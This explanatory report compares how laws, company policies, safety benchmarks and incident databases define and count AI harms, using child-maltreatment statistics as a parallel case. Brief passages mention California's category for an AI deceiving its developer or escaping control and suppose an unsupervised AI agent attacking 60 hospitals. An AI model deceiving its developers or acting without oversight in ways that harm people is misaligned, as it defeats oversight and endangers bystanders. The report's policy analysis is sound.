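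The RAISE Act bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set an even higher threshold of at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of SB 53. One death caused by an outside attacker would fall well short of either standard. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

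The table compares these duties.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Lowest level of harm | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | One death or one serious harm to health | Yes, or a large-scale infringement of rights | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable models, to the AI Office | The same, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Yes, except possibly for breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
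| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | One injury after theft of weights or loss of control; otherwise more than 50 people or $1 billion | Yes, except for deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, to the state | Close to California's | As in California | 72 hours |

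Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits. Under all of these laws, the company decides whether an event meets the definition, a weakness that audits could help with. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the break-in at Hugging Face to argue that the US needs better rules on sharing information about such incidents.

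### What developers prohibit, and what they track

A developer lists harms in two places. Its usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, and its safety framework describes which model abilities would be dangerous enough to need stronger protection before release.

Usage policies mostly list kinds of misuse. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 has more than a dozen headings, including attacks on critical infrastructure, attacks on computer systems, weapons, fraud, harm to children, misinformation and election interference. Google's policy of December 2024 has four broad groups: dangerous or illegal activities; attacks on the security of others; sexual, violent or hateful material; and deception. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 is organized by the company's goals, with headings such as protecting people and keeping minors safe.

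The three companies' policies differ more in their headings than in their contents, so a researcher who compared only the top-level headings would find far more disagreement than there is. All three prohibit help with hacking, weapons and the sexual exploitation of children. Their less central prohibitions differ more. OpenAI, for example, lists real-money gambling as a prohibited use, and Anthropic prohibits several uses of its models in policing and surveillance.

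Under any of these policies, the attacker broke the rules as soon as he asked for help. The company could close his account even if the break-in failed, and if it succeeded, the policy would have no separate category for the patient's death. Like Aber and Zigler's definition for researchers, these policies disregard the outcome. This suits a company that wants to stop an attack before anyone is hurt, but it makes the number of banned accounts a poor measure of how much harm the company's models have caused.

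Safety frameworks cover far fewer harms. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has identified three on which there is some consensus: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour by the model. The EU's code of practice has a similar list but adds harmful manipulation.

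The companies' own frameworks, as they stood in 2025, depart from this consensus in several places:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. An earlier version had also tracked persuasion, which OpenAI removed.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covered CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and AI research, and it added harmful manipulation a few months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion.
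- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 set formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI that does AI research. It kept cyberattacks under review without a formal threshold.

These thresholds measure what a model can do. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A model could reach this level even if nobody has misused it. If somebody attacked a hospital with a model well below this level and a patient died, OpenAI would have reason to treat the attack as evidence about the model's abilities, but the framework has no place to record the death itself.

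Definitions of the most serious AI harms also differ in scale. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Chin's definition of a catastrophic risk gives several million deaths as an example, while California's "catastrophic risk" begins at 51 deaths or serious injuries. Two people who agree that society should prevent catastrophic AI risks could therefore be thinking of events that differ in size by a factor of many thousands.

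### What a safety test counts as a failure

Version 1.0 of AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark that grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent, sorts 12 hazards into three groups. The five physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. The five non-physical hazards are non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, invasion of privacy, and intellectual property violations. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context, because the same answer may be acceptable in one product but not in another.

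Broadly, a response violates the standard if it helps with, encourages or endorses the conduct. The code the attacker received would fall under non-violent crimes, which include hacking. Defrauding a pensioner also falls there, so the category alone would not show which of the two a model had helped with. The evaluator judges only the text, so the patient's death would not move the response to one of the physical hazards.

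MLCommons drew up the list in a working group of people from companies, universities and civil society. A trial version in 2024 had 13 hazards but tests for only seven. By version 1.0, the group had moved elections from a separate hazard into specialised advice. Such a change can be sensible, but comparing the two versions' results on elections then requires going back to the individual prompts. Agreement within the group also does not show that outsiders would have chosen the same 12 hazards.

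The list has nevertheless spread beyond the benchmark. Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for filtering prompts and responses, has categories based on MLCommons's hazards, plus one for the abuse of tools that run code. A developer that installs the filter also adopts most of the list. A taxonomy can become common this way without formal agreement, because using an existing one takes less work than writing another.

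AILuminate grades a model by how often its responses violate the benchmark's standard. A model earns an Excellent if fewer than 0.1 percent of its responses do. For most of the lower grades, the benchmark compares the model with a reference built from freely available models, and a model that produces more than three times as many violations as the reference gets a Poor. One dangerous answer therefore counts as a violation but doesn't by itself give the model a low grade, even though an attacker needs only one.

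### Merging the lists

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) combines the risks listed in eight government policies, from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 company policies into one taxonomy, known as AIR 2024. The taxonomy has four levels. The top level has four groups: risks from the system and its operation, risks from content, risks to society, and risks to legal rights. The bottom level has 314 specific categories.

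The method has an advantage over starting from scratch because each category can be traced to a document that somebody uses. The researchers and their colleagues also turned the list into a benchmark of 5,694 prompts, AIR-Bench 2024. A regulator could use it to see how a model responds to requests that fall under the regulator's own categories.

But AIR 2024 takes only the categories from these documents. If a law covers a harm only after somebody has died, and a usage policy covers it as soon as somebody asks for help with it, AIR 2024 can put both under the same heading without recording the difference. Its sources also all predate SB 53, the EU's code of practice and the 2025 versions of the company policies, so it is now better evidence of how such documents can be merged than of what the policies contain.

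Chin's more recent survey of risk taxonomies does not measure how far company policies overlap, but it shows more agreement on a small set of extreme risks than across the whole field. The three threats that the industry forum accepts also appear in the EU's code. Outside that set, Chin found that the choice and grouping of catastrophic risks in the literature seemed "fairly subjective". Some works sort risks by who causes them, others by when they arise or whether they build up slowly. China's framework separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use. One US framework lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system and prescribes no types of risk.

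Chin proposes describing each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to one category. These include whether someone intends the harm, whether the model succeeds at something bad or fails at something good, and whether the effects reach people outside the activity. This would help with the hospital attack, which is a crime, a success of the model at a harmful task, and a harm to a patient who never used the model.

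Dimensions still leave room for disagreement. Chin defines a risk as "internalized" if its consequences fall mainly on those directly involved in the activity, and gives this label to CBRN weapons. But most people killed by a released pathogen would have had no part in the activity, so another reader could reasonably choose the opposite label.

### Category, threshold and unit

The next table shows where each group would file the hospital attack and what, if anything, is missing for it to count.

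| Document | Heading | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Outcome: cybersecurity breach and death | Probably nothing, if the model is large enough |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Outcome: death | A high-risk system as the cause |
| California's SB 53 | Outcome and cause: catastrophic risk from a cyberattack | At least 50 more victims or $1 billion of damage, and a model acting without human oversight |
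| Company usage policies | Misuse: hacking | Nothing, and the attack need not succeed |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability: cybersecurity | A model that reaches the threshold; the event itself does not count |
| AILuminate | Kind of response: non-violent crime | Nothing for that one response; a low grade needs a high rate of them |

Some of these differences are only in how harms are categorized, and a crosswalk between the categories would resolve several of them. Anthropic's heading for attacks on computer systems can map onto AILuminate's non-violent crimes. The mapping works in only one direction, because nobody could separate the hacking cases from a total that also includes fraud. A crosswalk also can't show what harm the hacking caused. A break-in can kill a patient or do no lasting damage, so a record would need separate fields for the misuse and its result. Some categories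 also have no counterpart. For example, discrimination by a credit-scoring system can be a serious incident in the EU, but SB 53 has no category for it.

A definition that requires one death and a definition that requires more than 50 differ in threshold. So do a law that applies only after harm has occurred and a usage policy that applies earlier. There may be good reasons for both high and low thresholds. A state emergency office probably does not want a report of every crime in which someone used a chatbot, while a company would be negligent if it waited for a death before closing an account.

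Laws, company policies and safety tests all cover sexual images of children, but they apply to different things. All three companies prohibit such images, AILuminate tests for child sexual exploitation, and since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate them. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The law therefore applies to a product on the market, while company policies apply to a user's request and AILuminate assesses a response. A single image would break a company's rules, but it would not by itself put the product in breach of the ban if the safeguards were reasonable.

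The unit a law counts can also decide whether an event reaches its threshold. SB 53 counts victims in "a single incident". Suppose an AI agent, working without supervision, attacks 60 hospitals and one patient dies in each. If this is one incident, it is a catastrophe under the law. If it is 60 incidents, each falls far below the threshold. The EU has a related problem. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* describes a submission in which critics object that the Commission's draft guidance concentrates on one system failing on one occasion, although some serious harms build up from many interactions between systems.

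Even the number of reports would be an unreliable measure of the number of incidents. Under the EU's code, a company sends a first report, an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. It may also combine several similar incidents in one report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's note on the Commission's template, says one would expect a clear field for the stage a report has reached, which suggests that the template has none. A count of reports could therefore include one long incident several times, or several short incidents only once.

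## How definitions change the recorded number of abused children

In 2005 and 2006, researchers working for the US government applied two definitions of child maltreatment to the same records. About 1.26 million children counted as maltreated under one definition and about 2.9 million under the other. Only the definitions differed, so they explain the gap. When two agencies report different totals, the cause is often unclear, because agencies usually also differ in their sources of information and in how much proof they require.

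### One survey, two totals

The records came from the *Fourth National Incidence Study of Child Abuse and Neglect (NIS–4)* (Sedlak, Mettenburg and colleagues, 2010), which covered a nationally representative sample of 122 counties and used two sources of reports. The 126 child-protection agencies serving those counties supplied basic data on every child whose case they accepted for investigation during a three-month period, and more detail on a sample of the cases. The other source was 10,791 professionals, called "sentinels", in schools, hospitals, police departments, day-care centres, shelters and similar places. They filled in a form on any maltreated child they came across in the same three months, including children whom nobody had reported to an agency.

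The agencies completed 10,667 forms and the sentinels completed 6,208. The researchers checked each case against the study's own definitions so that "neglect" would mean the same thing in every county. They removed duplicates so that a child described by both a teacher and a caseworker counted once. They then weighted the results to estimate a national total for a full year.

The Harm Standard requires harm except for a few kinds of maltreatment, such as the more extreme forms of sexual abuse, where the researchers could infer harm from the act. The wider Endangerment Standard also counts unharmed children if a sentinel thought maltreatment had endangered them or an agency had substantiated the maltreatment. It includes a few more kinds of perpetrator too, such as teenage caretakers in cases of sexual abuse.

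The table shows the estimated number of children under each standard. A child who suffered several types of maltreatment is counted under each type, so the counts for the types add up to more than the total.

| Type | Harm Standard | Endangerment Standard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All maltreatment | 1,256,600 | 2,905,800 | 2.3 |
| All abuse | 553,300 | 835,000 | 1.5 |
| Physical abuse | 323,000 | 476,600 | 1.5 |
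| Sexual abuse | 135,300 | 180,500 | 1.3 |
| Emotional abuse | 148,500 | 302,600 | 2.0 |
| All neglect | 771,700 | 2,251,600 | 2.9 |
| Physical neglect | 295,300 | 1,192,200 | 4.0 |
| Emotional neglect | 193,400 | 1,173,800 | 6.1 |
| Educational neglect | 360,500 | 360,500 | 1.0 |

The wider Endangerment Standard raises the number of neglected children much more than the number of abused children. Neglected children make up 61 percent of the total under the Harm Standard and 77 percent under the Endangerment Standard, while the share who suffered abuse falls from 44 to 29 percent. This is probably because abuse often injures a child at once, whereas neglect can continue for a long time before anyone can identify an injury. The toddler left alone for an evening, unhurt, would count only under the Endangerment Standard, and only if a sentinel learned of the evening and thought it dangerous.

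The definition also changes how types of neglect rank by frequency. Educational neglect, such as letting a child miss a lot of school, is the most common type under the Harm Standard and the least common under the Endangerment Standard. An official using the Harm Standard figures to plan services would probably be more likely to start with school attendance than one using the Endangerment Standard figures.

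The two standards also give different trends, though the contrast is not strong. Compared with the previous round in 1993, the total fell by 19 percent under the Harm Standard, a change that Sedlak and colleagues call only "close-to-significant", with a probability of up to 10 percent that it was due to chance. The total under the Endangerment Standard showed no statistically reliable change.

The number of abused children fell significantly under both standards, by 26 percent under the Harm Standard and 32 percent under the Endangerment Standard. Under the Harm Standard, no type of neglect changed reliably, so the fall in abuse brought the total down. Under the Endangerment Standard, the number of emotionally neglected children doubled from 584,100 to 1,173,800, which offset the fall in abuse.

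More parents may have emotionally neglected their children in 2005 than in 1993, or professionals may have become quicder to see danger. The Endangerment Standard relies on a sentinel's opinion that a child was in danger, or on an agency's decision to substantiate, so a change in professionals' judgement could raise the count even though the researchers used the same written standards in both rounds.

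The choice of standard can even change which children appear most at risk. Children with confirmed disabilities had a higher rate of emotional neglect than other children under the Harm Standard and a lower one under the Endangerment Standard. Sedlak and colleagues explain that these children were emotionally neglected less often, but were more often harmed when they were.

Both totals, and therefore the ratio of 2.3, cover only children whose maltreatment a professional noticed. Children under three had some of the lowest rates, possibly because fewer professionals see them before they start school.

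A similar test for AI harms would take one set of records and apply two definitions to it, such as the EU's "serious incident" and a wider definition that includes hazards. The records would have to include events in which nobody was hurt, and a company reporting only serious incidents would leave those out.

### Deaths missing from the official count

A child's death is counted as a maltreatment death only if someone decides that maltreatment was the cause and reports that decision to whoever keeps the total. Deaths should still be easier to count than neglect, because nobody disputes that the child has died. In the US, states voluntarily send their figures to a federal database, and the Children's Bureau publishes them each year in its *Child Maltreatment* reports.

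The official estimate of US deaths from child maltreatment in fiscal 2009 was 1,770. GAO's *Child Maltreatment* (2011), a review by the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the true number was probably higher. In 24 states, the figures came only from the child-protection agency, although many children who die from maltreatment have never come to an agency's attention. Only four states reported using data from the department that keeps death certificates. Officials in 28 states told GAO that their count was probably or possibly too low.

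Schnitzer, Covington and colleagues (2008), in *Public health surveillance of fatal child maltreatment*, had already measured the gap in three states. They used death certificates, child-protection records, police reports to the FBI and the files of child death review teams, in which doctors, police officers, social workers and others examine suspicious deaths. They found 258 maltreatment deaths in California, 192 in Michigan and 60 in Rhode Island. According to GAO, child-protection records alone missed between 55 and 76 percent of the deaths, and each of the other sources missed some too. The researchers found more than 90 percent of the cases when they combined two sources.

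A better definition of maltreatment would not have closed this gap, because the agencies had no record of many of these children. The gap was large in California in 2008, when the state's child-protection agency knew of 24 deaths from maltreatment, while an audit that compared five sources estimated 185.

States also define medical neglect differently. GAO lists seven states, including Texas and Ohio, whose definition covered failure to provide any special treatment a child needs. In four others, including Indiana and Minnesota, it covered only withholding treatment or nutrition from disabled infants with life-threatening conditions. If parents stopped giving insulin to a ten-year-old with diabetes and the child died, the death would fit the first definition but not the second.

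The federal government requires states to map their own categories onto the database's categories, which is effectively a crosswalk. GAO doubted that this removed the differences between states, because each state does the mapping after it has decided whether a death was due to maltreatment.

Federal officials told GAO that definitions mattered less than the difficulty of getting police, doctors and caseworkers to agree on the cause of a death. Some evidence supports this. An autopsy cannot easily distinguish sudden infant death syndrome from suffocation with a soft object. When an outside agency compared 186 Michigan cases from 2005 with medical records, it concluded that 37 deaths recorded as natural, accidental or undetermined should have counted as maltreatment. *Deaths of infants subject to forensic autopsy in Estonia* also reports evidence of abuse in a surprisingly high proportion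 of infant deaths that officials had attributed to disease, accident or an unknown cause.

Definitions and evidence are hard to separate in counts of abused children. Some Californian counties treated the death of a baby who had shared a bed with an adult as maltreatment, and others did not. Investigators from one county of each kind could agree on every fact about such a death and still record it differently.

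### Why recorded deaths fell in 2024

The latest federal figures, published in January 2026, include 1,773 deaths for fiscal 2024, according to CWLA (2026), a coalition of child-welfare organisations. This is almost exactly the 2009 figure. States have changed how they count since then, so the similar totals don't show that little has changed. All 50 states reported deaths for 2024, while three had reported none for 2009.

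Every state also has a programme for reviewing child deaths. But states differ in whether they add the reviewers' findings to the federal count (Edwards, Fong and Apel, 2025, *Foster Care and Child Maltreatment Mortality Rates in the US*). PACEs Connection's *Tragic inattention to lives cut short* describes six state review teams that tried to identify every maltreatment death in a recent year. Five found more deaths than their state had reported.

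A high rate of recorded maltreatment deaths can mean that a state is good at counting them. Edwards and colleagues report that most states' yearly rates between 2010 and 2022 were between 0.4 and 4.6 deaths per 100,000 children, and that Mississippi reached 11.2 in 2023. According to Cohen's blog post *Child Maltreatment 2024*, named after the federal report it criticises, Mississippi once reported only deaths that its chief medical examiner had classified as homicide by a parent or caregiver. It began adding deaths substantiated by its child-protection agency in 2007, and in 2014 it set up a special unit to investigate child deaths. Its count rose from 17 in 2010 to 76 in 2023.

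The national figure for 2024 was 10 percent below the 1,979 deaths of the year before. NCCPR's *Latest federal data show significant decline in child abuse fatalities* (2026), a post by an advocacy group that wants fewer children taken into foster care, called this probably the report's most significant finding. Cohen, who thinks recent reductions in foster care may have gone too far, argues that the fall was not real. She points out that five states together reported 210 fewer deaths, slightly more than the national fall of 206, and that each state's decline had an explanation unrelated to how many children had died.

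| State | Deaths in 2023 | Deaths in 2024 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 187 | 107 | Narrower definition of neglect, new screening rule, extra review of some findings |
| North Carolina | 107 | 46 | Errors in an outdated database |
| Maryland | 83 | 46 | Earlier figures included every death the agency had investigated |
| Illinois | 83 | 66 | Stricter review of sleep-related deaths |
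| Virginia | 55 | 40 | More investigations overdue |

In any year, some states report more deaths and others fewer, so the states with the largest falls will often account for most or all of the national change. The states' explanations are therefore better evidence than the arithmetic. Only those from Texas and Illinois concern what counts as neglect, and Illinois had not changed its definition. A senior administrator there had started checking whether the parents in each sleep-related death had shown "blatant disregard" for the danger.

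Changes in recorded numbers can be wrongly attributed to definitions. Maryland's count of child maltreatment deaths fell because the state corrected a reporting error, but *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (Finkelhor, Saito and Jones, 2026) attributes the fall to a change in definition. Maryland had told the federal government that its earlier figures were wrong. The correct number was 56 rather than 84 for 2021, and 40 rather than 68 for 2022, according to the Cambridge Spy's *Maryland has reported high child fatalities for years* (2025). Cohen reports that the agency had been submitting every death it investigated, when it should have submitted only those in which it had confirmed maltreatment.

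Since fiscal 2022, Texas law has counted an act or failure to act as neglect only if the caregiver showed "blatant disregard for the consequences" and the child was harmed or put in immediate danger. A parent whose toddler drowns during a few minutes of inattention may no longer be considered neglectful. According to the *Fiscal Year 2025 Child Maltreatment Fatalities and Near Fatalities Annual Report* (2026) from Texas DFPS, the state's child-protection agency, this change led to fewer deaths being recorded as neglect.

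However, the agency made two other changes soon afterwards. From September 2022, it stopped automatically opening a full investigation when somebody reported a child's death without explicit concern about maltreatment. In fiscal 2024, it began reviewing some neglect findings in fatal cases, such as drownings, to check that they fitted the new law. The state's own count fell most that year, from 164 to 99. The new wording may have had its full effect only once reviewers checked that investigators followed it.

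Cohen notes that findings of abuse also fell, which the new definition cannot explain because it applied only to neglect. In fiscal 2025, with no further changes to practice, the state's total rose by a quarter to 124. More children may have died from maltreatment that year, or the agency may have finished more investigations of earlier deaths. Either way, the count can change a great deal in a year when the rules stay the same.

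### Whether the long decline in abuse is real

The number of living children agencies recognise as victims has been falling for much longer. Finkelhor and colleagues calculate that substantiated sexual abuse fell by 70 percent, physical abuse by 63 percent and neglect by 31 percent between 1993 and 2024. In the latest year, the total number of victims fell by about 3 percent to 532,228. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026) attributes much of the latest fall to policy and practice, and so does not accept it as a true trend. By contrast, HHS, the federal health department, presented the previous year's fall as a result of efforts to protect children.

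The long decline in abuse is probably at least partly real. The National Incidence Study, which used fixed standards and did not rely only on agencies, also found large falls in abuse between 1993 and 2005–2006, including one of about 40 percent in sexual abuse under both standards. The evidence for a decline in neglect is weaker. Finkelhor and colleagues suggest that agencies have begun to recognise new forms of neglect, such as babies affected by drugs and children exposed to domestic violence, and that these may hide a fall in the older forms.

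### Comparing states by their policies

If definitions affect the count, we might expect states with broader definitions to record more maltreatment. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine State Child Maltreatment Policies*, Luo, Epstein and colleagues (2026) compared 411 policy items across the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico in 2021. The items included definitions, who must report, and how agencies screen and investigate cases.

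The researchers first had to turn written policies into numbers. They tried six language models, which scored each state's answer to an item from 0 to 1 according to how strongly it supported the item's title. For an item on how far reporting is decentralised, one model gave 0.90 to a state where each county has its own hotline and 0.59 to a state where no county does. The researchers chose DeBERTa, which did best overall on several consistency tests. They had no correct answers to compare its scores with, so they could not calculate an error rate.

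A statistical method that groups items that vary together then produced three dimensions: the breadth of the definitions, the strictness of the reporting duties, and the use of "alternative response", in which an agency offers lower-risk families help without a formal investigation. A second method sorted the 52 jurisdictions into four groups with similar policies. The table gives each group's average outcomes. Recurrence means further maltreatment of a child the agency had already identified as a victim.

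| Group | Main features | Victims per 1,000 children | Recurrence per 1,000 children | Deaths per million children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (12 jurisdictions) | Broadest definitions, strictest reporting duties, most alternative response | 9.65 | 0.52 | 21.63 |
| 2 (6 jurisdictions) | Weakest reporting duties, average definitions | 17.51 | 1.74 | 25.74 |
| 3 (23 jurisdictions) | Narrowest definitions | 10.28 | 0.66 | 25.80 |
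| 4 (11 jurisdictions) | Fairly broad definitions, least alternative response | 11.74 | 0.68 | 23.20 |

The differences in recurrence were clearly significant (P < .001), but the differences in deaths were not (P = .89). The differences in the number of victims (P = .07) counted as significant only because Luo and colleagues had set their threshold at .10 instead of the usual .05, reasoning that 52 jurisdictions make a small sample.

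Recurrence also depends partly on the number of victims. A state that identifies more victims has more children who could appear in its records a second time, and Luo and colleagues divided recurrence by all children rather than by earlier victims. Group 2 had about 3.3 times as much recurrence as group 1, but it also had 1.8 times as many victims.

The more serious problem is that the study's reasoning is circular. It treats the number of substantiated cases as an outcome of a state's policies, but those policies also determine which cases the state substantiates. Suppose two states each receive 1,000 reports, 400 of them true. The first state investigates every report and substantiates all 400. The second sends half of the families, including 200 of the true cases, to alternative response, which makes no formal finding, and substantiates the other 200. The second state appears to have half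 as much maltreatment, though the same number of children suffered it.

Group 1 had the broadest definitions but the fewest recorded victims, the opposite of what one would expect from the National Incidence Study. Group 1 also made the most use of alternative response, which could explain the pattern. Johnson-Motoyama and colleagues (2023), cited by Luo and colleagues, found about 19 percent fewer substantiated reports in states with such programmes. They also found 17 percent less use of foster care, so some of the difference in reports may reflect real benefits to families.

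Luo and colleagues repeated their comparison using every report that agencies had accepted, whether or not it was substantiated. Group 2 still had the highest rates, but only its difference from group 3 was significant. This check removes the effect of substantiation but not that of screening, which also differs widely between states.

A separate analysis used only the 18 items about deaths. The group with the least clear definitions of a maltreatment death had 47.91 deaths per million children, at least about twice the rate of any other group (P = .03). Luo and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions may interfere with reporting and intervention, and so contribute to more deaths. But the group had only three members, and vague definitions might instead let officials count more deaths as maltreatment.

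The researchers acknowledge that differences in recording may explain part of their results, but they still suggest that states might benefit from combining strict reporting duties, broad definitions and alternative response. Supporting that advice requires evidence that doesn't depend on the agencies' own decisions, such as hospital injuries or surveys of children. Comparing AI incidents between jurisdictions using only legally required reports would raise the same problem. California would seem to have fewer serious incidents than the EU partly because its law requires companies to report fewer of them.

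### Separating definitions from other causes

Missing sources can distort a count as much as a change of definition. If agency records miss 55 to 76 percent of maltreatment deaths, the full number is 2.2 to 4.2 times the recorded number. Counts under the two standards of the National Incidence Study differed by a factor of 2.3. These figures measure different things, so they don't show which problem is worse in general. But a country that perfected its definitions and kept using one source could still miss most maltreatment deaths.

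Standards of proof seem at first to have an even larger effect. GAO cites an analysis of 2007 data that grouped states by the evidence an agency needed to substantiate a report. The 20 states that required only credible evidence had 13.3 victims per 1,000 children. The 28 that required a preponderance of the evidence (maltreatment was more likely than not) had 9.4. The two that required clear and convincing evidence had 1.7.

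Two states are too few to conclude much from, and states with different standards also differ in other ways. Day, Tach and Mihalec-Adkins (2022), another study cited by Luo and colleagues, attributed a 12 to 13 percent fall in substantiated reports to adopting a higher standard of proof. The gap between the first two groups of states is 29 percent, so the simple comparison probably exaggerates the effect.

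Reporting practices can move the number of reports and the number of recorded victims in opposite directions. Day and colleagues found that reports rose by 32 percent in states that required more people to report, set up a central intake system and hired more staff, while substantiated reports fell by 5 to 6 percent. A newspaper could describe abuse in the same state as rising or falling, depending on which figure it used.

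Even complete official counts would leave out children whose maltreatment nobody noticed. The absence of a finding also does not mean that a child was safe. *Quantifying sources of bias in longitudinal data linkage studies* cites several studies in which children with unconfirmed reports had health problems similar to those of children with confirmed reports.

Two teams can also report the same total while disagreeing about which children were neglected. They could read the same 1,000 files and each record 100 neglected children, but have only 40 of those children in common. They would discover this only by comparing their decisions child by child.

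## What public records of AI incidents capture and miss

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By the end of 2025, the OECD's monitor was adding nearly as many every month as the database had recorded all year. The two differ in how they find stories, who judges them and what they count as a single entry.

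### How the main records work

The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment, and its editors don't decide whether the allegations are true. They add to their rules as new kinds of cases come in, and ask people who doubt that an event qualifies to submit it anyway. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, wrote that the editors were still refining their criteria eight years after he began the project.

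The database's editors group all articles about the same event into one incident. In January 2025 it held 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 media reports, so counting articles instead would have given a total about five times as high. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent total of over 1,600 incidents.

According to the AI Incident Database, some of its incidents don't meet the stricter definition used by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group whose taxonomy the database hosts. That definition requires someone or something that suffered, a harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

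The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) identifies incidents from news coverage rather than submissions, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.

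The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) classifies an event as an incident only if there was actual harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. AIM groups articles by event but collects them for only four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. In mid-September 2026, it listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards.

The third main record is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC). Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim describe it in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* as a voluntary database that, like the AI Incident Database, invites the public to submit alleged incidents and filters the submissions. Its name suggests a wider scope, since a controversy need not involve harm and an algorithm need not be AI. Adding its total to those of the other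 two records would therefore combine different units, and would also count many events more than once.

### Why the totals differ

The AI Incident Database averaged 30 incidents a month in 2025. AIM averaged 326 a month over the six months to January 2026, about eleven times as many. The two periods only partly overlap, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. AIM's figure isn't higher because it includes hazards, since Stanford HAI took it from a search limited to incidents.

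The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, while AIM counts an event as an incident only if harm has occurred, so the difference in thresholds should make the AI Incident Database larger. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from how the two databases collect incidents. AIM searches the news automatically in many languages. The AI Incident Database depends on submissions and editors' time, and Stanford HAI considers it skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases. Measuring exactly how much of the gap comes from definitions and how much from collection would require matching the two sets of entries one by one.

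Some of the gap also comes from how AIM's language models apply the definition. In September 2026, researchers showed that AI tools could exploit a flaw in voting equipment in the US state of Georgia to match voters to their ballots. AIM lists this as an incident on the grounds that the harm was real because someone had demonstrated the flaw. It looks more like a hazard on a plain reading of the OECD's definitions, unless the demonstration exposed somebody's vote.

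Eight of the 17 AIM entries dated 12 to 14 September 2026 are hazards. Seven of these report people warning about AI or proposing to restrain it, including the UN's human rights chief and China's minister of state security. Recording these as hazards is like opening a child-protection file because someone gave a speech about neglect. Two of the seven also seem to describe the same call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development. The eighth hazard concerns worries about a new Meta product.

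AIM also dates entries by news coverage. One incident from the same week is dated 14 September because Iowa officials announced how they would spend a settlement with Meta over harm to teenagers' mental health, although that harm had built up over years.

These habits make it hard to tell whether AI incidents are becoming more common. The AI Incident Database's yearly count rose by 55 percent in 2025, and AIM's monthly count rose too, but the OECD reports that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, therefore uses AIM to study which themes gain and lose coverage. Stanford HAI reports that, in a survey of organisations, the share that had experienced an AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025, though among those the proportion with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent.

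Public records of AI incidents can't show how many incidents there are in total. OECD's *AI Incidents* describes the incidents reported in the media and academic publications as probably only a small subset. Failures before release are especially rare in the public record. The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries and classified 2 percent of them as failures before release.

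### Why companies and governments share so little

McGregor expected the AI Incident Database to be part of a federation of databases, through which companies and governments would share incidents they had collected themselves. He named the organisation behind the project the Responsible AI Collaborative for that reason, but the federation has not formed.

McGregor attributes companies' reluctance to record AI harms to legal liability. A person who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and a catalogue of AI incidents lists harms. If a company writes a candid account of how its chatbot contributed to a suicide, the family's lawyers may be able to obtain it in court. McGregor points to a trial in March 2026 in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar cases pending. Companies do keep user complaints and bug reports, which contain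 some of the same information but aren't labelled as records of harm.

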